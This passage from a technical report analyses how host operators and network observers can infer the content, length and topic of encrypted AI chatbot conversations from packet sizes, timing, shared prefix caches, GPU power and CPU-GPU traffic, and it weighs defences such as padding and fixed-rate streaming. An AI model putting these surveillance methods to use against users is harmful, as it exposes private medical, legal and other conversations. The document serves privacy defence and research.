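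The attack relied heavily on knowledge of the assistant's writing style. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on ordinary web text instead, it succeeded on 5% of openings. With the original training, it succeeded on 28% of openings on new topics. The attack's success rate was 30% to 53% on traffic captured from OpenAI's and Microsoft's browser services, and 18% on OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. A host operator could easily get suitable training data if it knew which model it was hosting and could buy answers from the same service.

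### What providers changed, and what is still exposed

Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to six weeks of messages. Cloudflare added a field containing a string of random length to every streamed piece.

Providers made a second round of fixes in 2025, after the *Whisper Leak* researchers warned them about an attack the researchers had developed, which uses timing as well as size. The researchers report that OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never responded. OpenAI now adds random characters to streamed pieces by default, though customers can switch this off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

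Zhang and colleagues surveyed how services streamed their answers in 2025. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots grouped and padded their output, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. DeepSeek's chatbot sent each token in its own packet. DeepSeek's API put up to three tokens in a packet, with 264 bytes of wrapping for each token. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totaling twelve characters, because 804 = 3 × 264 + 12.

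Apps built on a protected service can undo its protection by unpacking the padded pieces and streaming the text to their own users token by token. Zhang and colleagues tested such a chatbot, built on a GPT model. Their classifier picked the right topic out of ten for 92% of medical conversations and 89% of legal ones. It relied almost entirely on sizes, since the number of tokens arriving together predicted the topic little better than chance. With the grouped lengths from GPT-4o's API, accuracy was 73% for medical conversations and 81% for legal ones. Zhang and colleagues describe that API as unpadded, so they probably measured it before OpenAI's change in August 2025.

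Protection against the host operator also depends on where the padding is added. Cloudflare's gateway pads answers from any provider, but a host operator upstream has already seen the original sizes before the answers reach the gateway. If the TEE encrypts the answer all the way to the user's device, the gateway can't insert a padding field, so the software in the TEE has to add the padding before it encrypts. Microsoft's advice to use a VPN has a similar limit, because a VPN hides traffic from the local Wi-Fi network but not from the server at the other end.

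### What length alone can reveal

The operator learns much less from total length than from the length of each token, but total length can still reveal something about the content. A 60-byte request is probably a short question and can't contain a full hospital letter. A 6,000-byte request is more likely to include a pasted document or an earlier conversation.

If the operator has a set of candidate documents, it can look for one whose size matches the message. Suppose it has 1,000 documents with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 10,000 bytes. The chance that another document in the set has the same length as the one sent is about 10%. However, if the user adds a question of unknown length, up to 200 bytes, about 20 other documents will usually fit. The operator can therefore use length to confirm a strong suspicion, but length is a poor way to identify an unknown text.

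Templates make it easier for the operator to infer a prompt's contents from its size. If an app inserts a diagnosis into a fixed 2,000-byte prompt, a 2,006-byte request fits "asthma" and a 2,012-byte request fits "tuberculosis". The operator can learn the template's length by using the app, and if the list of possible diagnoses is short, only one may fit.

Requests that keep growing suggest a continuing conversation, and each increase shows roughly how much the last exchange added. The length of an answer can also hint at the task. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of prompt affects how much a model writes, and that a classifier that also used timing could distinguish six kinds with 77% accuracy.

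### Padding and its cost

Padding adds dummy data so that messages of different lengths look the same size. TLS 1.3 allows it but leaves the amount to developers. Adding the same amount to every message uses bandwidth without hiding any lengths. Jeliński (2022) noticed in *TLS1.3 record padding* that Java was doing this, adding exactly 16 zeros to every record. A contributor to IETF's *Possible timing attack on TLS 1.3 padding mechanism* recommends padding in the application, whose developers know what lengths to expect.

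An AI service could round every prompt's length up to the next power of two, from 256 to 131,072 tokens, which gives ten possible sizes. The 1,500-token hospital letter would become 2,048 tokens, and so would every other prompt between 1,025 and 2,048 tokens.

Information theory measures the remaining leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If pᵢ is the share of requests that end up at size i, the average leak per request is

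H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Message size reveals the most on average when all ten sizes are equally common. Without padding, there are 131,072 possible lengths, and the maximum average is 17 bits. A rare size reveals more than the average. If only one request in 1,000 falls into the largest size, an operator who sees one learns roughly 10 bits.

If prompts padded to size B have lengths spread evenly between B/2 and B, their average length is ¾B, so padding adds a third more data on average. A prompt just over B/2 nearly doubles in size. Very short questions grow by a larger factor, but the 256 tokens they are padded to take up only about a kilobyte.

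Spacing the padded sizes further apart hides more about a message's length but adds more overhead. If each size is r times the one before, the same calculation gives an average overhead of (r − 1)/(r + 1).

| Padded sizes, up to 131,072 tokens | Number of sizes | Maximum average leak | Average extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 131,072 | 17 bits | None |
| Each about 1.41 times the last | 19 | 4.2 bits | 17% |
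| Each double the last | 10 | 3.3 bits | 33% |
| Each four times the last | 5 | 2.3 bits | 60% |
| One size for everything | 1 | 0 bits | The hospital letter grows 87-fold |

At four bytes per token, even the 131,072 tokens in the last row take up only about half a megabyte, less than many photos. Text is small enough that a service can pad it generously when sending it over the network.

### Random padding and repeated requests

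Cloudflare and OpenAI chose random padding instead of fixed sizes. This hides individual tokens well, but the randomness partly cancels out over a long answer. If each of the hospital answer's 400 pieces gets between 0 and 31 extra characters, an average of 15.5, the operator can estimate the answer's length by subtracting 400 × 15.5 from the total. The typical error is about 185 characters (9.2 × √400) in a 1,600-character answer. The operator can also still count the 400 pieces.

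If the service sent an answer of the same length 100 times, the operator could average the totals and reduce the error further, to about 18 characters. *Length Hiding Padding for TLS Protocol* (Pironti and Mavrogiannopoulos, 2013) states that researchers had already shown random padding to be ineffective against this kind of analysis.

Fixed sizes do better here because a repeated prompt always has the same size, so the operator learns nothing new from it. But the information revealed by different requests from the same user still adds up. Ten unrelated prompts can reveal up to 33 bits in total, and the answers can reveal more.

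Suppose the hospital conversation starts at 1,500 tokens and each exchange adds 425. With power-of-two padding, the operator sees two requests of 2,048 tokens, then five of 4,096, then one of 8,192. If it assumes steady growth, it can calculate that each exchange added between 342 and 511 tokens, even though the padding hid the exact length of every request. This works only if the operator can tell that the eight requests belong to the same conversation.

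### Padding the computation

Padding a message hides its size but not how much computation it requires. If the software in the TEE strips the dummy data before the model runs, the GPU processes only the 1,500 real tokens, and the host operator can estimate the prompt's length from how long prefill takes. The developers of GnuTLS, a software library for web encryption, warn that processing time can reveal a length that padding was meant to hide. Hiding the tokenizer's memory accesses also leaves the prompt's length exposed. Lee and colleagues found that the number of table lookups depends almost entirely on that length.

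To close the gap, the model has to process the dummy tokens too. If prefill time grew in proportion to length, 2,048 tokens would take 0.41 seconds instead of 0.3. Padding every prompt to 131,072 tokens would delay the first word of the answer by at least 26 seconds. Padding that is practical for network traffic can therefore take too much GPU time to be practical for the model.

To pad an answer, the model would have to keep generating tokens after the answer was complete. Rounding the hospital answer up from 400 tokens to 512 would keep the GPU busy until 10.52 seconds instead of 8.28. The user would not have to wait for the dummy tokens, but the service would have less capacity for other customers. Always generating 2,048 tokens would take 41 seconds for every answer, however short.

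Delaying the packets takes less computation than doing extra work, but it protects against fewer observers. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who use response speed to infer whether the service had already processed part of the prompt. It found that delaying only the first token is unsafe. At the hospital answer's pace, ten more tokens would pile up during a 0.2-second delay, and sending them all at once would reveal the delay. The defence therefore delays every token by the same amount. That can mislead someone who sees only the packets, but the host operator can also observe when the GPU starts and stops working.

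## Request timing and the rhythm of streamed answers

The host operator can time each request and each encrypted piece of the answer, even when padding makes the messages look the same size.

### From seconds to tokens

If a prompt has p tokens and its answer has n, the total time is roughly

T ≈ F(p) + (n − 1) × d,

where F(p) is the time to first token and d is the time per output token. For the hospital letter, this gives 8.28 seconds. *Mirage* uses a more exact version that adds up the individual gaps between tokens instead of multiplying by an average.

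An operator who knows d, the decoding time per token, can estimate the length of an answer by dividing its total decoding time by d. About 8 seconds of decoding at 20 milliseconds per token gives about 400 tokens. If the operator's value for d is 5% too high or too low, the estimate becomes about 380 or 420 tokens, still close enough to tell a short refusal from a full explanation.

The prompt's length is harder to recover. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, split the time to first token into the trip through the gateway, the wait in the queue and the computation. Only the computation depends directly on the prompt. If the GPU processes a prompt in one pass with nothing else in the batch, their formula for the computation comes down to

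a₀ + a₁p + a₂p²/2.

The squared term arises because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Sun and Xiao fitted the full formula to an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the duration of each pass with a typical error of 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds. At the rate in the hospital letter example, 0.2 milliseconds per prompt token, that error equals about 12 tokens. An operator with the same model and GPU could fit the same curve, but would still have to subtract the time each request spent in the queue.

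Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, measured how closely response time follows answer length. On models running alone on a local machine, the correlation was at least 0.987, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers it was 0.370, so a straight-line fit explained only about 14% of the variation. Most of the noise came from the server, where the time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%. To correct for this, they sent the service a small request of their own every minute and used the median of five measurements.

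Even a rough estimate of a response's length is useful to an attacker when there are few possible answers. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie asked models to sort texts into two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and to explain each choice. The models often wrote longer explanations for one category than for the other. The attack used GPT-4o's total response time to identify the right category 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

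They also recovered the target language of translations by dividing the answer's size in bytes by the response time, which works because a tokenizer uses more tokens for some languages than for others. With 50 translations, the average precision was 76% to 83% on three translation models, and 100% for Chinese and Russian.

### What disturbs the estimate

With batching, a server processes many requests in the same pass and they all finish the pass together, so the time per token depends on what other customers are doing. If a busy server slows from 20 to 30 milliseconds per token and an operator estimating length from timing still assumes 20, a 400-token answer looks like 600 tokens.

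Queueing mostly affects the estimate of the prompt's length. A wait of 0.1 seconds makes the hospital letter look like 2,000 tokens instead of 1,500. Under heavy load, queueing can hide the length completely. In Sun and Xiao's tests, skipping the computation for 2,048 tokens typically saved 20 to 40 milliseconds, while requests waited seconds in the queue. Very long prompts are still detectable. When Sun and Xiao sent prompts to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the delay before the first token distinguished prompts of at least 98,000 tokens from 64-token prompts with an advantage of at least 0.76, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty.

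**Prefix caching** shortens the first delay. A server can keep the intermediate values it computed for the beginning of a prompt (the prefix) and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. When the user asks a follow-up question about the hospital letter, the request contains 1,900 tokens that the server has already processed and only 25 new ones, so the answer may start almost at once. The timing alone would suggest a very short prompt, but the operator can also see that the request is 7,700 bytes long and infer that it probably continues an earlier conversation.

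**Hidden reasoning** delays the first visible token. If the model writes 600 reasoning tokens before the visible answer, the first visible token arrives after 0.3 + 600 × 0.02 = 12.3 seconds. An operator who attributed the whole delay to prefill would estimate a prompt of 61,500 tokens. The 6,000-byte request is far too small to hold that many tokens, so the operator could instead attribute the extra 12 seconds to about 600 tokens of reasoning.

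Tool calls add pauses. If the model stops for two seconds to search the web, the simple formula overcounts by 100 tokens. The operator can often recognise the pause and subtract it, because a streamed answer shows a gap and the search request leaves through the host's network.

### Why the rhythm reveals more than the length

The formula assumes that tokens come out at a steady pace, but many services use speculative decoding, which makes the pace depend on the text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and the process starts again from there. This is faster because checking several tokens takes much less time than generating them one by one.

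Predictable text therefore arrives in larger bursts. After "high blood", the small model will probably predict "pressure", but it may fail on the name of an unusual drug. If each pass yields two tokens on average, the hospital answer takes about 4 seconds instead of 8, so the simple formula gives 200 tokens. The operator's estimate of the length is worse, but the operator can also see a sequence of burst sizes, such as 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, that depends on the words.

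In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) carried out the first attacks on the rhythm of streamed answers. They recorded only the gaps between packets and limited every answer to 150 tokens, so that answer length could not help the attack. On open-source systems, they could recognise the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming, with more than 90% precision. The results were weaker on ChatGPT and Claude, where they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language.

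Burst sizes are a stronger signal than the gaps between packets if packet sizes reveal them. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked a server more than 1,500 miles away. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time using packet sizes and 14.4% using gaps alone, compared with 2% for guessing. On a simulated busy server, accuracy from gaps fell to 6.4%, while accuracy from sizes stayed the same. Padding each token to the same length did not stop the attack, because a packet with three tokens was still larger than a packet with one.

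The list of 50 questions made the task much easier than it would be in ordinary use. When users asked the same questions in different words on three other speculative-decoding systems, the best accuracy ranged from 19% to 40%. Randomness in the answers also reduced accuracy, from 77.6% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0 (a setting that makes the model choose its words more freely).

### Testing guesses against a shared cache

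If a service shares one prefix cache among all its customers, an attacker can use it to test guesses about someone else's prompt. Suppose a hospital uses a standard letter and the attacker knows everything before the patient's name. The attacker sends the letter with one possible name and times the first token. A fast start suggests that the server has recently processed the same text. By repeating this with further guesses, an attacker can recover a prompt piece by piece. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that needed about 110 to 310 requests per recovered token, with success rates of 89% or more.

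*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference between a fast and a slow start grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster GPUs and disappears under heavy load.

Many services have already restricted cache sharing. Sun and Xiao cite an audit that found shared caches on 7 of 17 commercial services, after which providers limited sharing to requests from the same account. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. The open-source server vLLM can separate caches but does not do so by default.

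These studies assume the attacker is an ordinary customer. A host operator could also open an account, and it could make the timing difference clearer by holding back other customers' packets until the server was quiet.

### Finding a rare topic in encrypted traffic

For *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted records in each streamed answer and the times between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier on this data and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

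Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of the topic's conversations that the classifier flags. The main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the researchers give 50% as the score for guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

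Classifiers usually scored higher on sizes than on timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It sent about 18 tokens at a time, and a classifier scored 83% on its timing and 79% on its sizes.

Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. The researchers therefore projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projection gives 100% precision at 20% recall. If 100 in a million conversations were about money laundering, a classifier would flag 20 of those 100 and no others.

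This projection is much less certain than it looks. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, so 100% precision means no false alarms in 2,343 attempts. One false alarm would correspond to 4.3 per 10,000, and precision at 20% recall would drop to

0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4%.

Some projections do drop this suddenly. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. The experiment is good evidence that a topic leaves a recognisable trace in the packets, but it is too small to show that anyone could search a large provider's whole traffic for a rare topic without getting mostly false alarms. The researchers also collected their data before OpenAI, Microsoft and others changed how they stream answers, so the main scores describe services without those defences.

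### Identifying the model and the kind of task

The benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026 covers more kinds of inference. They ran ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and sent each one 60 prompts, 100 times per prompt, for 60,000 conversations in total. From the encrypted packets, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 models, accuracy was still 92%. The classifier could also distinguish between two models built on the same base model. The most useful evidence was the size, length and spacing of packet bursts.

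Even if a provider encrypts the user's choice of model, the rhythm of the answer would therefore probably give it away.

The prompts fell into six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. In a detailed test on prompts the classifier had never seen, it was 67.4% accurate using only the answer's packets, below the headline figure of 77% but well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Timing alone gave 55.4%, slightly more than packet sizes alone. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics. Each category had only ten prompts, so it is hard to know how well these figures would hold for the much wider range of prompts people write.

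Pouryousef and colleagues also studied teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing software, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. The classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Without any information about sizes, it still reached 54% to 59% from the timing and pattern of the calls, compared with 10% for guessing. Padding every packet to the same size would therefore not hide the kind of task.

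The agents' traffic also reflected how the team was organised. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on teams in which every agent could talk to every other and tested on teams with a central planner, or the reverse.

### What carries over to the host operator

In most of these studies, the attacker is an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. A host operator sees the same packets earlier, so attacks based on packet sizes should work at least as well for the operator.

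Timing attacks should work better for the operator, though probably not dramatically better. The operator avoids internet delays, but Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that the server causes more of the variation in timing than the network does. The operator can correct for some of the server's variation by measuring how busy the server is. Pouryousef and colleagues' results need the least adjustment, because they ran the models and recorded the packets on the same server, capturing the agents' traffic on an internal connection.

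Other customers of the service can learn much less than the host operator, which can time a user's packets directly. Sun and Xiao tested whether a customer of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could detect from their own request that someone else had just sent a very long prompt. They found no effect beyond measurement noise.

These results apply less well when many users share one encrypted connection. A gateway may accept requests from thousands of people and pass them all to the TEE through a single connection. Suppose 50 answers are in progress, each at 50 tokens per second. The host operator sees 2,500 small pieces per second and can't tell which answer each one belongs to. It can count the answers in progress and may notice when one starts or ends. But if several start and end at about the same time, it can't reliably match each start to its end.

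Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate each conversation from the rest. A classifier trained on separate conversations would get little useful information from a connection that many users share. Sharing a connection protects users less at quiet times, when one user may have it alone. It also fails to protect them if the host operator runs the gateway, because each user's request arrives there separately.

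### Reshaping the stream

A service can change the sizes and timing of its packets before they leave the TEE. The table lists the main options and their waiting times for the hospital answer at 20 milliseconds per token.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | *Whisper Leak*: score for GPT-4o mini fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Wei and colleagues: accuracy on the most exposed system fell from 100% to 27% | Up to 8.7 times as much data for the text |
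| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues: accuracy fell to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much data for the text |
| Grouping tokens | *Whisper Leak*, 5 tokens: 98.2% to 94.8%. Wei and colleagues, 20 passes: 65% to 9% on one system, 100% to 52% on another | New text every 0.1 seconds (5 tokens) or 0.4 seconds (20 passes) |
| Dummy packets | *Whisper Leak*: 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic, no added delay |
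| Fixed-rate delivery | Strong protection according to *Whisper Leak*, which gives no score | Dummy data and some delay |
| No streaming | Hides the rhythm but not the total time | First word after 8.28 seconds instead of 0.3 |
| A separate cache for each user | Stops users from testing guesses against each other's prompts | Chu and colleagues: first token 2.3% to 38.9% later |

The percentages from *Whisper Leak* and from Wei and colleagues measure different things. Wei and colleagues' classifier had to pick one question out of 50, while the one in *Whisper Leak* was trained on thousands of examples to recognise a single topic.

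A small drop in *Whisper Leak*'s score can also matter more than it seems. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, about the same as on the padded and injected versions in the table. At that score, the projected precision for a rare topic was only 2.3% at 10% recall. *Whisper Leak* concludes that random padding probably makes current attacks impractical.

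Sending tokens in groups protects better when the groups are larger. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which would turn the hospital answer into eight packets, roughly one per second. An attacker's projected precision in identifying a rare topic from its traffic was 0.4% or less. In *Whisper Leak*'s simulation, groups of about five tokens removed most of the risk for most models but did little for GPT-4o mini.

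Sources disagree about how well grouping and padding prevent attackers from reconstructing whole conversations. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), a study of traffic from AI agents, calls these defences "largely effective". Zhang and colleagues report that their NetEcho attack recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations despite the defences in use. The attack finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, then uses a language model to write text that fits the observed packets. Both judgements may be right, because Zhang and colleagues found full defences in only one of the seven kinds of deployment they examined. Their targets were also easier than a general chatbot, because each application dealt with a single field and the attacker could collect examples from it in advance.

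Hiding only one feature of the traffic rarely helps. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed either all their timing measurements or the packet sizes, the classifier identified models just as well from the remaining data.

Fixed-rate delivery hides both packet sizes and timing. The software in the TEE could send one 1,024-byte packet every 0.1 seconds, filled with dummy data if the model had produced nothing new. If speculative decoding produced more tokens than fit in one packet, the rest would have to wait, so the user would lose some of the speed gained from speculative decoding.

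The end of the stream would still reveal the answer's length. The hospital answer would take about 80 packets, so an observer could estimate its length as 400 tokens, to within about five. To hide this, the service could keep sending dummy packets until a standard stopping point, such as 10.3 seconds for every answer of up to 512 tokens. The whole stream would total about 105 kilobytes, and the dummy packets would need no GPU time. A network observer would then learn only which stopping point the answer reached, though the host operator might notice that the GPU had finished earlier.

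Switching off streaming makes the user wait and still exposes the total response time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie's attack on GPT-4o used only that total. They also tried asking models for explanations of exactly 60 words, so that both categories would take equally long. With this change, the success rate of the attack using exact token counts fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%, on Google's Gemma 2. Delaying every translation to match the slowest language would work more reliably. They estimate that this would add 13% to the average time on two of their translation models and 93% on the third.

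A server can protect prefix caches either by separating users or by hiding the time that caching saves. Separation slows larger models more. Chu and colleagues measured delays of 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. To avoid this delay, Sun and Xiao let all requests share the cache but hold back the first token until about when it would have been ready without the cached text. In their tests, an attacker's advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The server kept 98.4% of its original throughput, compared with 94.5% when each account had its own cache.

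Other designs intervene only after detecting suspicious reuse. Pennas and colleagues allow the first reuse of a prefix by another user, and *Mirage* lets a limited number of early guesses through at full speed. Sun and Xiao object that one correct guess is enough to reveal that someone else used the text, so the first attempt most needs protection.

Giving each user a separate cache protects better against a host operator than delaying answers does. Sun and Xiao trust the machines that run the model, and *Mirage* assumes a secure hypervisor, so neither design hides that the GPU does less work when it finds cached text. With separate caches, the GPU does the full computation even when a guess matches another user's prompt, so the host operator has no drop in work to detect. Answers to a user's own follow-up questions would still start sooner, unless the service also stopped reusing cached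 text within a conversation.

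## GPU activity, power and traffic between CPU and GPU

Dummy packets can hide an answer's length from someone watching the network, but a host operator who can tell when the GPU stops working can still estimate the length.

### What the host can still read from the GPU

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read a GPU's utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Profiling tools also expose performance counters, which are hardware counts of events such as memory reads.

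Confidential mode hides most of this from the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each GPU belongs to one virtual machine and that only the NVIDIA driver inside that machine accesses it. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool gets its readings from the driver, so the operator can't simply run the tool on the host. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, except in a developer setting that keeps the encryption.

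Confidential mode limits how well even software inside the virtual machine can measure GPU activity. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timer in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, can return negative durations in this mode. NVIDIA's profiler also turns off its GPU tracing. They describe both as deliberate protections against side channels.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper doesn't list the card-health readings that the server's management processor can still obtain, so it's unclear from the paper whether the host can read the GPU's power, utilisation or memory use. Temperature seems the most likely to remain available, because data centre operators have to detect overheating cards.

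The operator can measure power without the GPU's own reading, because it supplies the electricity and can meter it at the server or, with extra equipment, at a single card. The GPU's temperature responds to changes in power too slowly to show how long a short answer took. Memory use would probably reveal little about one request, because serving programs commonly reserve most of the GPU's memory when they start.

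Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested what the host can read directly from an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). A GPU keeps its settings and status in registers, small storage locations that the host can normally reach through a 16-megabyte window. The researchers read this window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

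| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Confidential mode cut the number of register fields with a readable value from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why the remaining ones need to stay readable.

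The scan can't show whether those 1,042 fields are dangerous, because a field could hold anything from a serial number, which would reveal nothing about a request, to a counter that rises with every command, which would reveal a lot. An operator could send test requests and read the fields repeatedly to see which ones change. Gu and colleagues don't report such an experiment, but they did find one readable register that changes when the GPU logs a new memory fault. They rate the risk as low because faults are rare in a working program.

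### Why prefill and decode draw different amounts of power

Computation limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, according to *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), a study of leaks between customers who share a GPU.

Simple arithmetic shows why. For each token, the GPU does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of the model's weights. A weight takes up two bytes in a common format. If the GPU processes m tokens in the same pass, it does

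2m operations / 2 bytes = m operations per byte read.

For the hospital letter, that is 1,500 operations per byte during prefill and only one during decode. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Prefill therefore keeps the arithmetic hardware busy, while decoding a single answer leaves it idle more than 99% of the time. Arithmetic uses a lot of electricity, so prefill normally draws more power than decode.

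The two phases are harder to tell apart using the standard utilisation figure. It is the share of time the GPU is running any program at all, so it can be close to 100% in both.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the GPU draws 650 watts during prefill, 400 during decode and 100 when idle. A meter that took a reading every 10 milliseconds would show 0.3 seconds at 650 watts and then about 8 seconds at 400, from which the operator could estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer. A meter that averaged over each second would show one reading of 475 watts, then several of 400. The operator could still tell that the answer took about eight seconds, but could no longer distinguish a short, intense prefill from a longer, milder one.

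Confidential mode doesn't smooth out these differences. Asad and Grunseid found that it left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, because the GPU spent more time waiting for encrypted transfers.

Even slow power readings can follow activity accurately. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one program sent a message by switching between arithmetic and idling in half-second slots. A second program, under another user account and in a separate partition of the same GPU, recovered all 25,920 bits using only power readings for the whole board. Unlike a language model, the first program was designed to produce a clear signal, and the GPU was an A100, which predates confidential mode. But half a second covers only 25 tokens of the hospital answer, so similar readings could locate the end of an isolated answer fairly well.

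Batching makes a single answer much harder to find. If the GPU is decoding 50 answers together, it does about 50 operations per byte, and this falls to about 49 when the hospital answer ends. Other answers also change this number as they start and end. A new prompt's prefill stands out more, but many serving programs split long prefills into pieces and run them alongside decoding, which spreads out the peak.

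Power therefore says most about individual requests when the server is quiet, which the host operator can arrange.

### What the encrypted traffic leaves in the open

Traffic between the CPU and GPU gives the operator a more detailed record than a power meter does, because it passes through staging buffers in memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues traced this traffic on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP and one H100. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its activity, and they inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a host operator could. They found six paths that the traffic takes between the CPU and GPU.

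| Path | What it does | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Manages the GPU | Command headers and queue positions, but not the commands themselves |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Lets the driver read and write protected GPU memory | Timing that depends on the transfer's size |
| Memory faults | Reports invalid memory accesses | When a new report arrives |
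| Unified memory | Moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory erasure | Clears GPU memory after use | The erasure commands, which it can read but not alter, and completion signals, which it can do both to |
| CUDA | Carries the prompt and weights, and starts the model's computations | Unknown, because the software is closed |

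The GPU driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable. The header includes a sequence number, a checksum and the number of queue slots the command uses. Gu and colleagues say that when a command needs more than one slot, an observer can use this number to identify the command's type with high accuracy.

The host first has to find the queue. This is easy because the driver keeps a table of the queue's memory addresses, and the table's first entry is its own address. The host can check each 4,096-byte page until it finds one that starts with that page's own address. In the researchers' 64-gigabyte virtual machine, there are about 17 million pages to check.

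A host that finds the queue can count the commands and change the markers that show which one comes next. It could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, although it couldn't write a valid command of its own. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and markers too. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

How much the headers reveal about a request depends on what passes through this queue while a model runs. Asad and Grunseid's account suggests that every command starting GPU work does. If so, the 181 commands per decode step in their test program would each leave a readable header. At that rate, the hospital answer would produce about 72,000 headers, and the host could calculate the number of tokens by dividing that total by 181.

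In their tests, Gu and colleagues found instead that CUDA's closed software handled most of the work of starting computations, out of view of the part of the driver they were monitoring. They could see which encryption keys CUDA requested, and they reason that it must encrypt the prompt, the weights and the launch commands, but they couldn't confirm this or check what remains readable. Outsiders therefore know least about the path that matters most for inference. Watching the shared memory while a model generated tokens would show whether the number of headers grows with the length of the answer.

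#### What transfer times and sizes add

Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 memory transfers through the control processor during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took clearly longer. Gu and colleagues suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

For larger transfers through the GPU's copying hardware, the speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell imply about 31 microseconds for 4 kilobytes and 35 microseconds for 64 kilobytes. Transfer time starts to grow in proportion to size only at around a megabyte, by about 0.1 milliseconds per megabyte. The hospital letter's 1,500 tokens would take up about 6,000 bytes if the software used four bytes for each, so the operator could learn almost nothing about the prompt's length from the duration of the transfer.

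Encryption doesn't hide the size of the data, so the host could learn a great deal from it. If the host could pick out the transfer that carried the tokens, it could divide the 6,000 bytes by four to get the exact token count, rather than an estimate from the text's size in bytes. Nobody outside NVIDIA can easily tell how recognisable that transfer is, because it uses the path that Gu and colleagues could not inspect.

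Decode adds a regular signal because, as Asad and Grunseid explain, the serving software copies the newly chosen token back to the CPU at each step. For the hospital letter, a small transfer would appear in the staging buffer every 20 milliseconds. The transfers would stop when the answer ended, even if dummy packets continued on the network. In a batch, one transfer can carry the new tokens for every answer, so the host might learn how many answers were in progress but not easily which one had ended.

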